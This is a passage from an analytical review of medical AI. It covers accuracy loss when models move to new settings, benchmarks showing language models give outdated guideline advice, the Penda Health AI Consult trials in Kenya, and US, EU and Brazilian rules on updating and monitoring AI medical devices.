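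"Elsewhere" covers validation in another country or another city. A model moved from one wealthy Chinese city to another would count, so the 74.1% figure does not estimate performance in low-resource clinics. The category also overlaps with "familiar setting", defined as the same country or city, because a move between two cities in one country fits both.

The two groups contain different studies, which may differ in the diseases, the difficulty of the cases and the clinicians' experience, so the results do not show that any one model fell from 82.9% to 74.1%. Comparing AI with clinicians on the same cases reduces this problem. By a rough calculation from the published P-values, if AI's advantage were the same in both groups, a difference of 7.8 points or more would occur by chance at most about 2% of the time. The advantage was therefore probably smaller in the studies from elsewhere, although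 the change of place may not be the reason. The calculation treats the studies as independent, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some may share models or data.

A P-value of .45 also does not show that AI and clinicians were equally accurate. It implies a 95% confidence interval from about 8 points worse than clinicians to 4 points better. For lower-middle-income countries, the interval runs from at least 21 points worse to 10 points better, which is so wide that it supports almost no conclusion. To show that AI was no worse in practice, researchers would need to set the largest acceptable loss in advance and then rule out anything larger. If that limit were 5 points, for example, neither interval would rule out a larger loss.

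Accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, is also a crude measure, because two readers with the same accuracy can have very different effects in a clinic. If 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, a reader who misses 10 of them and raises 190 false alarms is 80% accurate, and so is one who misses 90 and raises 110 false alarms.

The review's search ended in January 2024, more than two years before publication, and the included studies go back to 2000. The results therefore provide little evidence about the newest imaging models, and Chen and colleagues warn that they may not apply to language models.

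### Is matching clinicians good enough?

Chen and colleagues argue that a model that loses its advantage over clinicians can still be useful if it performs about as well as they do. Where few clinicians are available, it could help decide which patients need further tests. Krones and colleagues report that Europe has an average of 36.6 doctors per 10,000 people, compared with 2.9 in Africa. In Ecuador, one hospital tool for diagnosing COVID-19 from CT scans stayed in use despite mixed results because there was no other option.

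The argument is reasonable, but it depends on which clinicians the model is compared with. Chen and colleagues note that staff in poorly resourced hospitals may be overworked or lack specialist training, so a model that matches them could still mean poor care. In the researchers' own table, however, clinicians in lower-middle-income countries had the highest accuracy, though about eight studies are too few to settle the question. Chen and colleagues recommend judging a model against an objective clinical standard as well as against local staff.

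The value of a model also depends on what happens after it flags a patient. A tuberculosis model as accurate as a radiologist would help a district that has sputum tests but no radiologist. It would help much less where the laboratory has more samples than it can process, because each false alarm could delay testing for someone who has the disease.

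## Language models as medical advisers: old guidelines and unfamiliar clinics

A language model that gives medical advice may have learned a guideline that doctors have since replaced, or its advice may depend on tests and drugs that a clinic does not have. The Korean Society for the Study of Obesity, for example, changed its treatment guidelines between 2018 and 2024 as new drugs became available. A model that learned the older version could recommend an outdated treatment in any clinic, and even a model that learned the newer version could recommend a drug that a rural clinic cannot get.

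### Questions made from changed guidelines

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, studied the effect of time on language models' medical knowledge using TempoMed-Bench, a set of 721 multiple-choice questions. To build it, they started with 23,195 possible guidelines from PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers. A language model linked guidelines to earlier versions from the same organisation on the same topic, which produced 3,411 histories. Where both versions were available in full, a model searched for recommendations that had changed for the same patients and condition, and another model filtered out poor matches.

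Each question describes a patient and names a guideline and its year. The options are the recommendation from that guideline, the recommendation from an earlier version, two plausible treatments or tests that match neither, and "I don't know". The researchers asked each question with the options in three different orders, because some models tend to choose the option in a particular position.

They tested 14 models without search. The table shows how seven of them answered:

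| Model | Current advice | Outdated advice | Neither | "I don't know" | No valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| MedGemma 4B | 60.1% | 25.0% | 14.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.2% | 22.7% | 18.8% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| MedGemma 27B | 53.7% | 15.6% | 6.3% | 24.4% | 0.1% |
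| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 9.1% |

GPT-4o had the lowest accuracy of all 14 models, mainly because it often chose "I don't know". When it picked either the current or the outdated advice, it picked the current advice 86% of the time, compared with 82% for GPT-5 and 71% for MedGemma 4B. A clinic might prefer a model that often answers "I don't know" to one that scores higher but gives more outdated advice. MedGemma, Google's medical version of Gemma, scored only two points higher than the Gemma model of the same size.

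### Why newer guidelines are harder

Accuracy fell in roughly a straight line as the guidelines got newer, and the decline began well before the knowledge cutoff. If the cutoff were the only cause, accuracy should have stayed level until that date and then dropped sharply.

The weight of older literature could produce this pattern. Suppose other authors discuss every guideline at the same rate, m times a year. In training text that ends in year T, a guideline published in year t then has

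mentions = m × (T − t).

If each guideline is mentioned 100 times a year and the training text ends in 2024, a guideline from 2012 has 1,200 mentions, one from 2018 has 600 and one from 2023 has 100. The count falls steadily for newer guidelines, with no sudden drop near the 2024 cutoff.

An outdated guideline can also have more mentions than its replacement for years. Suppose a guideline from 2014 was replaced in 2021, and whichever guideline is current gets 100 mentions a year. By 2024, the old advice has 700 mentions and the new advice has 300. Even if every author switched immediately, the new advice would not catch up until 2028.

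In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) found direct evidence of this imbalance in the public training data of OLMo 2. They searched the data for the titles of medical reviews, and the average number of matches fell almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest.

But the amount of text cannot be the whole explanation, because the models in the table chose the current advice at least twice as often as the outdated advice. Newer articles may state that a recommendation has changed, and the question names the year of the guideline.

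The test may also be too small to reveal a sharp drop. The current guidelines date from 2008 to 2026, so there are an average of about 38 questions per year. With that many questions, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 15 points. Models may also answer some questions about guidelines published after their cutoff correctly, because new guidelines often follow trials that the training text already covered. Newer questions may also be harder, and Guan and colleagues had no control model to rule this out.

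### Advice that was correct at the time

Doctors sometimes need to know an old guideline, for example to judge whether a patient's treatment in 2016 was reasonable. Guan and colleagues therefore changed the year in each question to that of the earlier guideline, which made the outdated option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 79.7% to 37.7%, and GPT-4.1's from 78.1% to 27.4%, close to what random guessing among the four treatment options would give. (These starting figures are higher than those in the table, apparently because they leave out invalid and "I don't know" answers.)

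Guan and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten the older guidelines during training. The models may instead have largely ignored the year. The patient and the options stayed the same, so a model that ignored the year would give the current advice both times.

A further test supports the second explanation for some questions. The researchers checked whether models agreed with an old and a new recommendation for each year from 2000 to 2026. An ideal model would switch from the old to the new in the year of the update. GPT-5 did so for 3.6% of guideline pairs and GPT-4.1 for 1.8%, which probably means two pairs and one pair out of 55. For 21.8% of pairs, GPT-4.1 accepted only the newer recommendation in every year, including years before its publication. More often, both models' answers followed no clear pattern. The scoring may have been strict, since a few stray answers out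 of 54 could break a pattern.

### Medical reviews that changed their conclusions

Vladika and colleagues built a larger set of questions from Cochrane reviews, which combine evidence from many studies and are often updated. Their first dataset, MedRevQA, has 16,501 questions based on reviews from 2000 to January 2024. A model must decide whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. GPT-4o mini wrote the questions and answers. Two people with medical or biomedical training checked 100 of them and judged 95% of the questions and 92% of the answers correct.

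The second dataset, MedChangeQA, contains the 512 questions whose answers changed when researchers updated the review. One is whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary infections in children. In 2011 the evidence was insufficient, but by 2019 it supported a benefit, perhaps a small one. The two reviewers checked all 512 answers by hand.

The researchers scored each model twice, against the old answers and against the latest ones. They then added the summary of the first paper that came up in a search of PubMed, a database of medical papers. The scores are F1 out of 100, averaged over the three possible answers:

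| Model | Against old answers | Against latest answers | Latest answers, with one paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 | 35.4 |
| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 | 39.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 | 38.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 | 42.2 |

Vladika and colleagues conclude that all eight models they tested relied on outdated knowledge. The evidence for this is weak, because most models scored roughly the same as random guessing, about 33, against both the outdated and the current answers. The models gave the outdated answer to between 32% and 41% of the questions, and guessing would give it to a third.

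A cautious model can also appear outdated in this test. "Insufficient evidence" was the old answer to 46% of the questions but is the latest answer to 31%. A model that always gave that answer would appear out of date even if its training data included neither version of the review.

The full dataset gives better evidence of an effect of time. The average F1 of five models was lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. The models' training data ended in 2023 or later, so the training cutoff cannot explain a decline that began years before. As in TempoMed-Bench, however, later questions may have been harder.

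### Whether searching solves the problem

Adding one retrieved summary raised the score of every model in the table, but the highest score was still only 42.2. The search method was very basic. It took the first result without checking whether it was a review or the latest version, so a better search might raise scores much more.

Guan and colleagues tried two more advanced systems, ToolUniverse and Biomni, which let a model search medical databases and use other tools:

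| Model and tool | Current guidelines | Older guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |

The best combination still got almost half of the questions about older guidelines wrong. In one failure the researchers examined, the system found the right guideline, but a general web search added other documents that may have contradicted it. A date filter like the one Prior and colleagues used for German law might help. A clinic could apply it to a small collection of its country's guidelines, each labelled with its date, but someone would have to keep the collection up to date.

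### Contextual errors

Even the latest guideline may not suit a particular patient or clinic. *One Patient, Many Contexts* (Li, Reis and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting mistake a contextual error, meaning advice that looks reasonable but misses information about the patient or setting that should have changed it. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in February 2026 as *Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts*.

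One example is a patient who comes to an emergency department with severe symptoms after failing to see a cancer specialist. A reminder to make an appointment won't help if the patient lives far from the specialist, has no childcare or can't take time off work. Another example is a patient with a rare disease that affects the nerves and the lungs. A neurologist and a lung specialist may both miss the disease if each looks for a cause within their own field.

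Medical advice can depend on location even when a global guideline exists. The World Health Organization recommends isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug, as a preventive treatment for people with HIV in places where tuberculosis is common. Doctors disagree about when to start it, partly because the risks of tuberculosis and drug resistance vary between regions.

Contextual errors overlap with Price's contextual bias, but they do not always come from the training data. A model trained on plenty of data about rural clinics might still give the wrong advice if nobody tells it that the patient is in one.

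Li and colleagues propose "context switching", in which a model adjusts its reasoning to the setting when it answers, without retraining. For example, a model might rely on blood tests and notes when a clinic has no scans, or a coordinating program might pass a question to one of several specialised models. They argue that existing methods do not scale well. Writing a good prompt takes time and medical knowledge, which may both be scarce in a rural clinic. Retrieval requires documents about the setting, which are hard to find for some low-resource regions and less widely used languages.

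The article is a proposal and reports no experiments. Some parts of the proposed system, including retrieval and methods for combining specialised models, already exist, but the article does not show that together they reduce contextual errors. Even without retraining, the system would still need local data, because Li and colleagues say the original training data must include varied patients and care settings.

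The proposed remedy for the cancer patient is a chatbot that monitors symptoms at home and reports to the medical team. This might help the team notice that the patient is getting worse, but the patient would still need to reach a specialist for diagnosis and treatment.

### The same patient in two places

An invented case shows what a model needs to know. An adult has a fever, a severe headache, a stiff neck and confusion. These symptoms suggest bacterial meningitis, an infection around the brain that can kill within hours. The patient could be in either of these places:

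| | Teaching hospital | Rural clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Brain scanner | Available immediately | Four hours away |
| Laboratory | Can test spinal fluid | Rapid malaria and HIV tests only |
| Ceftriaxone, the first-choice antibiotic | In stock | Out of stock |
| Other antibiotics | Full range | Chloramphenicol and benzylpenicillin |
| Malaria | Only in travellers | Common |
| Staff | Specialists and intensive care | One nurse |

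At the hospital, doctors would give ceftriaxone at once and scan the patient's brain, because confusion can be a sign of raised pressure in the skull, which makes it dangerous to take spinal fluid. If the scan showed this was safe, they would take a sample of the fluid to identify the bacteria. At the clinic, the nurse should test for malaria, give the best substitute antibiotics the national guideline allows and arrange urgent transport.

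If the nurse typed only the symptoms, a model might recommend ceftriaxone and a brain scan. That would be good advice in the hospital, but the nurse could lose hours looking for the drug or delay treatment until after a scan.

Local disease patterns also affect the diagnosis. Suppose these symptoms are three times as likely in a patient with meningitis as in one with severe malaria. Then

odds of meningitis against malaria = 3 × (cases of meningitis / cases of severe malaria).

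If severe malaria is ten times as common as meningitis among the clinic's patients, the odds of meningitis over malaria are 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, so malaria is more than three times as likely. If meningitis is ten times as common at the hospital, the odds are 30 to 1. A positive malaria test would not rule out meningitis at the clinic, because many people in such areas carry the parasite without being ill. The nurse might have to treat both diseases.

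The model therefore needs the contents of the table, the current national guideline and facts about the patient, such as age, weight, allergies, pregnancy and medicines already taken. A nurse alone with a very sick patient has no time to type all this. The clinic's software could supply the fixed facts automatically, but drug stocks change from day to day, so someone would have to keep the stock list accurate.

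### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a Kenyan company that runs 16 clinics and handles more than 1,000 visits a day, has built a system that supplies some of this information. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. The system, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes during each visit, but the clinician makes every decision. A green signal means it found no problem, yellow offers optional advice, and red requires the clinician to read a warning before continuing.

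WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. AI Consult advised the clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound through a stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. The advice suited the clinic because following it required only a stethoscope.

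*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of AI Consult in 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians access to the tool, and the study covered nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, then looked for errors in the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool.

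The table covers the main study period, which began in March. The error rates are calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient history and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22–41%) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1–19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7–24%) |
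| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7–18%) |

Treatment improved, but the doctors still found errors in about half of the visits with AI Consult. Even when the final signal for treatment was green, they found a treatment error 34% of the time.

The doctors judged written notes without seeing the patients. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in record-keeping. The doctors often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Ratings by OpenAI's own models showed larger reductions in treatment errors, of 19% to 22%, but Korom and colleagues acknowledge that those models may give higher ratings to notes written with the help of a similar model.

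In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied two Nigerian clinics using a design that relies less on notes. Health workers wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. Doctors at the clinics compared the versions from before and after the feedback without knowing which was which, and the researchers also used laboratory tests.

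Visits also took longer with AI Consult, at a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. At those rates, eight hours of uninterrupted work would allow 29 visits instead of 37. In a crowded clinic, the extra time could make some patients wait longer or leave without care.

OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and chose the doctors who rated the visits. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda.

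### What happened to the patients

In follow-up calls eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

Penda's staff reported 12 safety incidents, seven of them in the AI Consult group. One patient died in each group. AI Consult had issued red warnings in both cases, but clinicians in the comparison group could not see warnings. The patient who died in the AI Consult group was an infant with low oxygen, and the warning may not have appeared because the system was still unreliable. The researchers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

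A separate randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed patients more completely. It enrolled 9,691 patients at Penda's 16 clinics from April to July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The Gates Foundation funded it and PATH, a global health non-profit, sponsored it. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days, which included deaths and symptoms that did not resolve. They had results for 96% of patients:

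| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with results | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 | 94 |
| Share | 2.2% | 2.0% |

The unadjusted odds of failure were about 8% higher with AI Consult. After statistical adjustment they were 23% lower, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The 23% decrease in treatment failures reported by WEMU appears to be this adjusted figure, because the actual number of failures was slightly higher with the tool. The trial found no evidence that AI Consult was unsafe, but it did not show that patients recovered better.

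A panel of six Kenyan family doctors judged the diagnoses and treatment plans better with AI Consult. According to ICT&health's *Generatieve AI verbetert besluitvorming in huisartsenzorg*, spending on antibiotics was lower, although clinicians prescribed them about as often. Patients in both groups were equally satisfied.

Better decisions may have had little effect on outcomes because many illnesses in primary care clear up without treatment. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial who works for PATH, estimates that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference. That is roughly enough to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.8%, by a standard calculation. Even a benefit that small might justify AI Consult's price of about four cents per patient, but the extra staff time would cost more than that.

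The comparison group may also have learned from the tool. The trial began four days after the first study ended, in many of the same clinics, so some officers in that group may already have used AI Consult. In the first study, a clinician reported that the better notes written by AI Consult users had influenced colleagues who did not have the tool.

### What local tailoring contributed

Penda adapted GPT-4o to its clinics through the prompt, without training it on Kenyan patients. The prompt described local diseases, Penda's clinics and their treatment rules, summarised the relevant guidelines, and gave examples of problems that should get each colour. Penda could also add guidelines newer than GPT-4o's training data, which ended in October 2023, about 18 months before the randomised trial began.

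During the first month, Penda used clinicians' feedback to correct contextual errors. For example, it stopped AI Consult from recommending tests that its clinics did not offer. The share of negative ratings fell from about 13% in the first two weeks to between 4% and 7% afterwards. But clinicians rated only about one response in eight, and Penda also made the tool faster during that month.

Some problems remained. One clinician said that the tool advised against injections even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and could not keep down tablets. Others wanted it to recommend locally available drugs and follow Kenyan guidelines more closely, including those for meningitis and heart attacks. A summary in a prompt can therefore leave out a rule that the clinician needs, or the model may fail to apply it.

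Neither Kenyan study compared AI Consult with an untailored version of GPT-4o, so the studies can't show how much the local prompt contributed. Staff training probably mattered too. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could have been due to chance. The reduction reached 13% after Penda began coaching clinicians and showing them how often they left red warnings unresolved, though the improved prompt and faster responses may also have helped.

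Before it introduced the language model, Penda had used a simpler tool. In 2019 and 2020, it added reminders based on fixed rules for some common conditions. Within a year, the share of care that followed guidelines rose from 40%, the national level, to more than 90%, though other improvement work took place at the same time. The language model could check many more kinds of visit than the reminders could.

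Penda's clinics are also better equipped than the rural clinic in the meningitis example. They are in and around Nairobi, have their own laboratories and pharmacies, and have used electronic records since 2017. A clinic with paper records would have to change how its staff work before it could copy the system.

In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) compared five language models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 cases written in Kenya. Doctors rated each answer on 11 measures, including whether the advice suited the setting, without knowing which model or clinician had written it. Written cases can cover local diseases and shortages, but they give the model a tidier description than a busy clinician may have time to type.

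*Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to record and transcribe community health workers' conversations with patients in Rwanda, to study whether language models could help with referrals and care. Many such workers have no formal clinical training. Working from these transcripts is a harder test for a model than checking a clinical officer's notes, because transcription errors could hide a symptom and a health worker may not know which questions to ask.

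## What regulators require when a medical model ages or moves

Penda Health could correct AI Consult's prompt whenever its clinicians complained. A company that sells an approved medical device often can't change it as freely, because a change that affects safety may need a regulator's permission. Regulation also determines who has to look for problems when an unchanged device becomes less accurate.

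The example in the table is an imaginary program that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Its maker gets approval in the United States, updates the program in the second year, and by the third year also sells it in Europe and Brazil. Laws rarely assign the costs, so the last column shows who would normally bear them.

| Step | Who must test or watch the program | Who pays |
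|---|---|---|
| US approval | The maker, with review by FDA | Maker |
| Update in year two | The maker, following a plan approved in advance | Maker |
| Year three in US hospitals | The maker investigates complaints; makers and hospitals report serious harm | Both |
| Sale in the European Union | The maker collects data on performance; an independent body audits the maker | Maker |
| Sale in Brazil | The maker applies to the national regulator, which may use a foreign review | Maker |
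| First day in a new clinic | Usually nobody has to measure accuracy there | The clinic, if it chooses to test |

These duties come from laws and regulations. Regulators also publish guidance, which is advice. Makers usually follow it because it shows what evidence the regulator expects, but they can use another method that satisfies the law.

### Planned updates in the United States

In the United States, a maker generally needs a new application before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining a model can easily count as such a change. Under a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes future updates in its original application and gets them approved with the device.

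Congress put predetermined change control plans into law in December 2022. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act removes the need for a new application when a change is consistent with an approved plan. It also lets FDA require a plan to include labelling, performance requirements for changes, and notification if the device does not work as intended.

The advice on writing a plan is in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced FDA's 2024 version. Both recommend three parts. For the eye program, they might contain the following:

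- The description of modifications states that the maker will retrain the program to accept photographs from a handheld camera.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the program, test it and release the update. It also sets the score that the new version must reach.
- The impact assessment weighs benefits against risks, such as lower accuracy on photographs from the original camera, and explains how the maker will reduce those risks.

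The number of test patients matters as much as the required score. Suppose the protocol requires a sensitivity of 85%, but the retrained program's true sensitivity is 80%. It would still pass by chance about one time in five if tested on 60 people with the disease, but only about one time in a thousand if tested on 600.

The FDA recommends that test data generally come from several sites that did not supply training data, which amounts to external validation. It also recommends that the data represent the patients and environments the device is intended for. Test data for a product intended for American hospitals can therefore meet this standard without including any patients from low-resource countries.

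A plan can cover both automatic updates and those made by people. It can also let the maker adapt the program separately to different hospitals, which would permit the kind of local tuning that helped in Vietnam. A plan would not cover adding glaucoma detection to the eye program, because that would change the program's intended use and require a new application.

Section 515C also prevents a series of planned updates from lowering the standard for later products. Many American devices reach the market because their makers show that the new device is equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change control plan, makers must compare the new device with the version from before any planned updates.

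Few makers have used these plans so far. Medtech Insight's undated *CDRH Tries Again On Proposal For Rapidly Communicating Policy Changes* reports about 107 authorised devices with plans, while FDA's list of AI-enabled devices has more than 1,000 entries. A plan lets a maker update a model but does not require the maker to look for drift.

### Who watches the device in its third year

American device makers must investigate complaints and report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. Hospitals must report such deaths to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker. These reports are better for detecting a broken pump than a model that is slowly becoming less accurate. If the eye program's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, it would miss 200 of every 1,000 people with the disease instead of 100. But no single missed case would reveal the decline, because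 the program had always missed some.

The FDA can require monitoring as a condition of approval or order a study of certain devices. It has no general rule requiring makers to keep measuring the accuracy of every AI device in use.

The FDA asked for advice on this problem in *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025). It acknowledged that makers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device behaves as conditions change. It asked which measures and data sources companies and hospitals use, what prompts them to examine a device more closely, and how they respond when performance falls. Comments closed on 1 December 2025.

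The request was explicitly not a policy proposal, and so far it has not led to a requirement to monitor. Two other FDA projects now address some of the same issues.

The first is guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. It will be advisory even when final. FDA published a 67-page draft in January 2025 (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). The final version was only a second-tier priority in FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, but in October 2026 the agency moved it to the top tier for the following year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

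The second began in August 2026, when FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, such as language models. The monitoring methods it considers include rerunning benchmarks at intervals, having clinicians review samples of the output, and checking for a decline in performance, according to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026). National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that makers may need to monitor the general-purpose model underneath their product. That model often belongs to another company, which may update it after the device is on sale, so the device could change without its maker doing anything.

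This paper isn't policy either. Rick Abramson, who directs FDA's digital health centre, has said the goal is formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency has more than 500 comments to consider, and RAPS's *GenAI* says they offer competing advice.

In January 2026, FDA reduced its oversight of some software that advises doctors by revising its guidance on which programs count as medical devices. According to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026), FDA will now generally not enforce device rules against a program that recommends a single option if that option is the only clinically appropriate one and the program meets the other criteria. Arnold & Porter's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* (2026) explains that FDA still considers whether the health professional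 can understand the basis for a recommendation.

The eye program would still be regulated as a device because it analyses medical images. The change matters more for programs that recommend treatment, which are the most prone to contextual bias. In the earlier chemotherapy example, a maker that considered only the specialist centre could conclude in good faith that only the stronger drugs were appropriate.

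### Monitoring duties in the European Union

European law goes further in requiring makers to look for problems. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, a maker must actively collect and analyse data on a device's performance and safety for as long as the device is in use. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually falls into a risk class that also requires certification by a notified body. This is a private organisation that a government has authorised to assess devices. The maker pays the notified body, which audits the maker at least once a year.

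The maker of the eye program would have to update a safety report at least every two years, or every year if the program were in a higher risk class. The maker would normally have to report a serious incident within 15 days. The regulation largely lets makers choose their performance measures in their monitoring plans, so two makers could both comply even if one checked calibration every month and the other relied mainly on complaints.

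The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI medical devices that a notified body must assess. Makers must monitor performance throughout the system's life, but can combine this with the monitoring they already do under device law. Hospitals must follow the instructions for use, watch how the system operates and tell the maker about risks. They must also keep any automatic logs under their control for at least six months.

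The European Union has delayed these duties to two dates. AI in medical devices falls under the later one, 2 August 2028, because its high-risk status comes from product safety law. The earlier date, 2 December 2027, applies to a separate list of high-risk uses that includes emergency patient triage, so a few medical programs could face it. Most of the new duties will not apply to a device already on the market by the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly. A maker that starts selling the eye program in 2027 could therefore avoid many of them for years.

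One article of the AI Act deals directly with moving a model. It requires training and test data to take into account the system's intended geographical and functional setting, to the extent that the system's purpose requires. A developer that trained the eye program on data from American teaching hospitals would therefore have to consider whether those data suited small European clinics. The article does not require a separate test at each clinic.

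The Act also has its own version of a change control plan. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but a change that the maker described in its original assessment does not count as one.

Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk AI system can take on the legal duties of its maker, and European device law has a similar rule. A small hospital that continues training a purchased model on data from local patients could therefore become responsible for documentation it could not produce. It may be safer for the hospital to supply the data and let the maker tune the model.

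### Moving to a country that relies on foreign approval

A regulator with few staff cannot repeat every review done in the United States or Europe. WHO encourages reliance, in which one regulator gives significant weight to another's assessment when making its own decision. Its *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) stresses that the regulator using the foreign assessment remains responsible for its decision.

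Under a 2024 instruction, Brazil's regulator, Anvisa, can use an approval from Australia, Canada, Japan or the United States to shorten its review of devices in the two highest of its four risk classes. The device must be essentially the same as the one approved abroad, and Anvisa still makes the final decision.

Reliance on another country's review works well for questions with the same answer everywhere, such as whether the software crashes or protects patients' data, but accuracy can differ between countries. An American review of the eye program might rest entirely on photographs that trained staff took with table-top cameras. A regulator that accepted this review would learn little about the program's accuracy in a district where nurses use handheld cameras without dilating drops. A Singapore system did badly in India under those conditions.

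Change control plans also complicate approval in other countries. Suppose Brazil approves the first American version of a model, and the maker then releases three planned updates in the United States. Hospitals in the two countries will use different versions unless Brazil also permits the updates. If Brazil permits them automatically, its regulator is accepting American tests of versions it has never seen.

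In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national agencies, finalised voluntary principles for countries that want to adopt change control plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

WHO also advises on models built elsewhere. Its *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021) warns that systems trained mainly on people in high-income countries may perform poorly for people in low- and middle-income ones. *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* (2023) recommends testing a system on independent data that represent the population and setting where it will be used, and monitoring high-risk systems more closely after deployment. Neither document binds makers unless a country writes the advice into its own rules.

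### Should every new setting require a local test?

The argument for requiring local tests is that models can fail in ways no foreign approval would reveal, as the British COVID-19 model did in Vietnam. Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever validated once and for all, because performance varies between places and over time. Price applies the same reasoning in proposing that the FDA require tests in low-resource settings.

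The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber's members include device makers, which have a financial interest in lighter rules. The comments also concern regulation in the United States, where patients can usually see a doctor if a tool is unavailable. The argument is stronger where there is no doctor. Price's warning about the Nirvana fallacy supports it, even though he wants makers to do more testing.

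Costs could also make a rule backfire. If each country required its own large study, a maker might recover the expense in Brazil but decide not to sell in a much smaller or poorer country. The rule would then keep a bad model away from that country's patients, but leave them with no model at all. If clinics had to pay for the studies instead, the poorest would be the least able to comply.

FDA is considering a different compromise for generative AI, accepting more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards. That could speed up access in hospitals with good records. It would be a poor approach to copy in clinics that cannot link predictions to outcomes, because patients there would face the extra uncertainty without the extra monitoring.

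Programs with riskier tasks should also be tested more before they are used. An unnecessary referral from the eye program may make a patient travel for a day, while a wrong chemotherapy recommendation can kill. Missing a case of eye disease is more serious than an unnecessary referral, though it matters less where nobody else would have examined the patient.

### Silent trials and shared testing sites

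A silent trial runs a model on local patients but hides its results from the staff treating them. Researchers later compare the results with confirmed diagnoses. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls this "shadow deployment" and lists it among the ways the FDA might let makers confirm that a generative device works. The other options range from a test on past patients' records to a randomised trial.

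A silent trial also avoids the feedback problem described earlier, because nobody acts on the predictions. Dutta and colleagues tested Epic's second sepsis model this way.

The delay depends mainly on how common the condition is. About 50 people with the disease are enough to estimate a sensitivity of 85% to within 10 percentage points. If 10% of people screened for eye disease need a referral, the trial needs about 500 people, and a clinic that sees 20 a day could finish in 25 working days. Testing a model that predicts deaths takes far longer, because an average hospital in the Kenyan pneumonia network would need around two years to record 50 child deaths.

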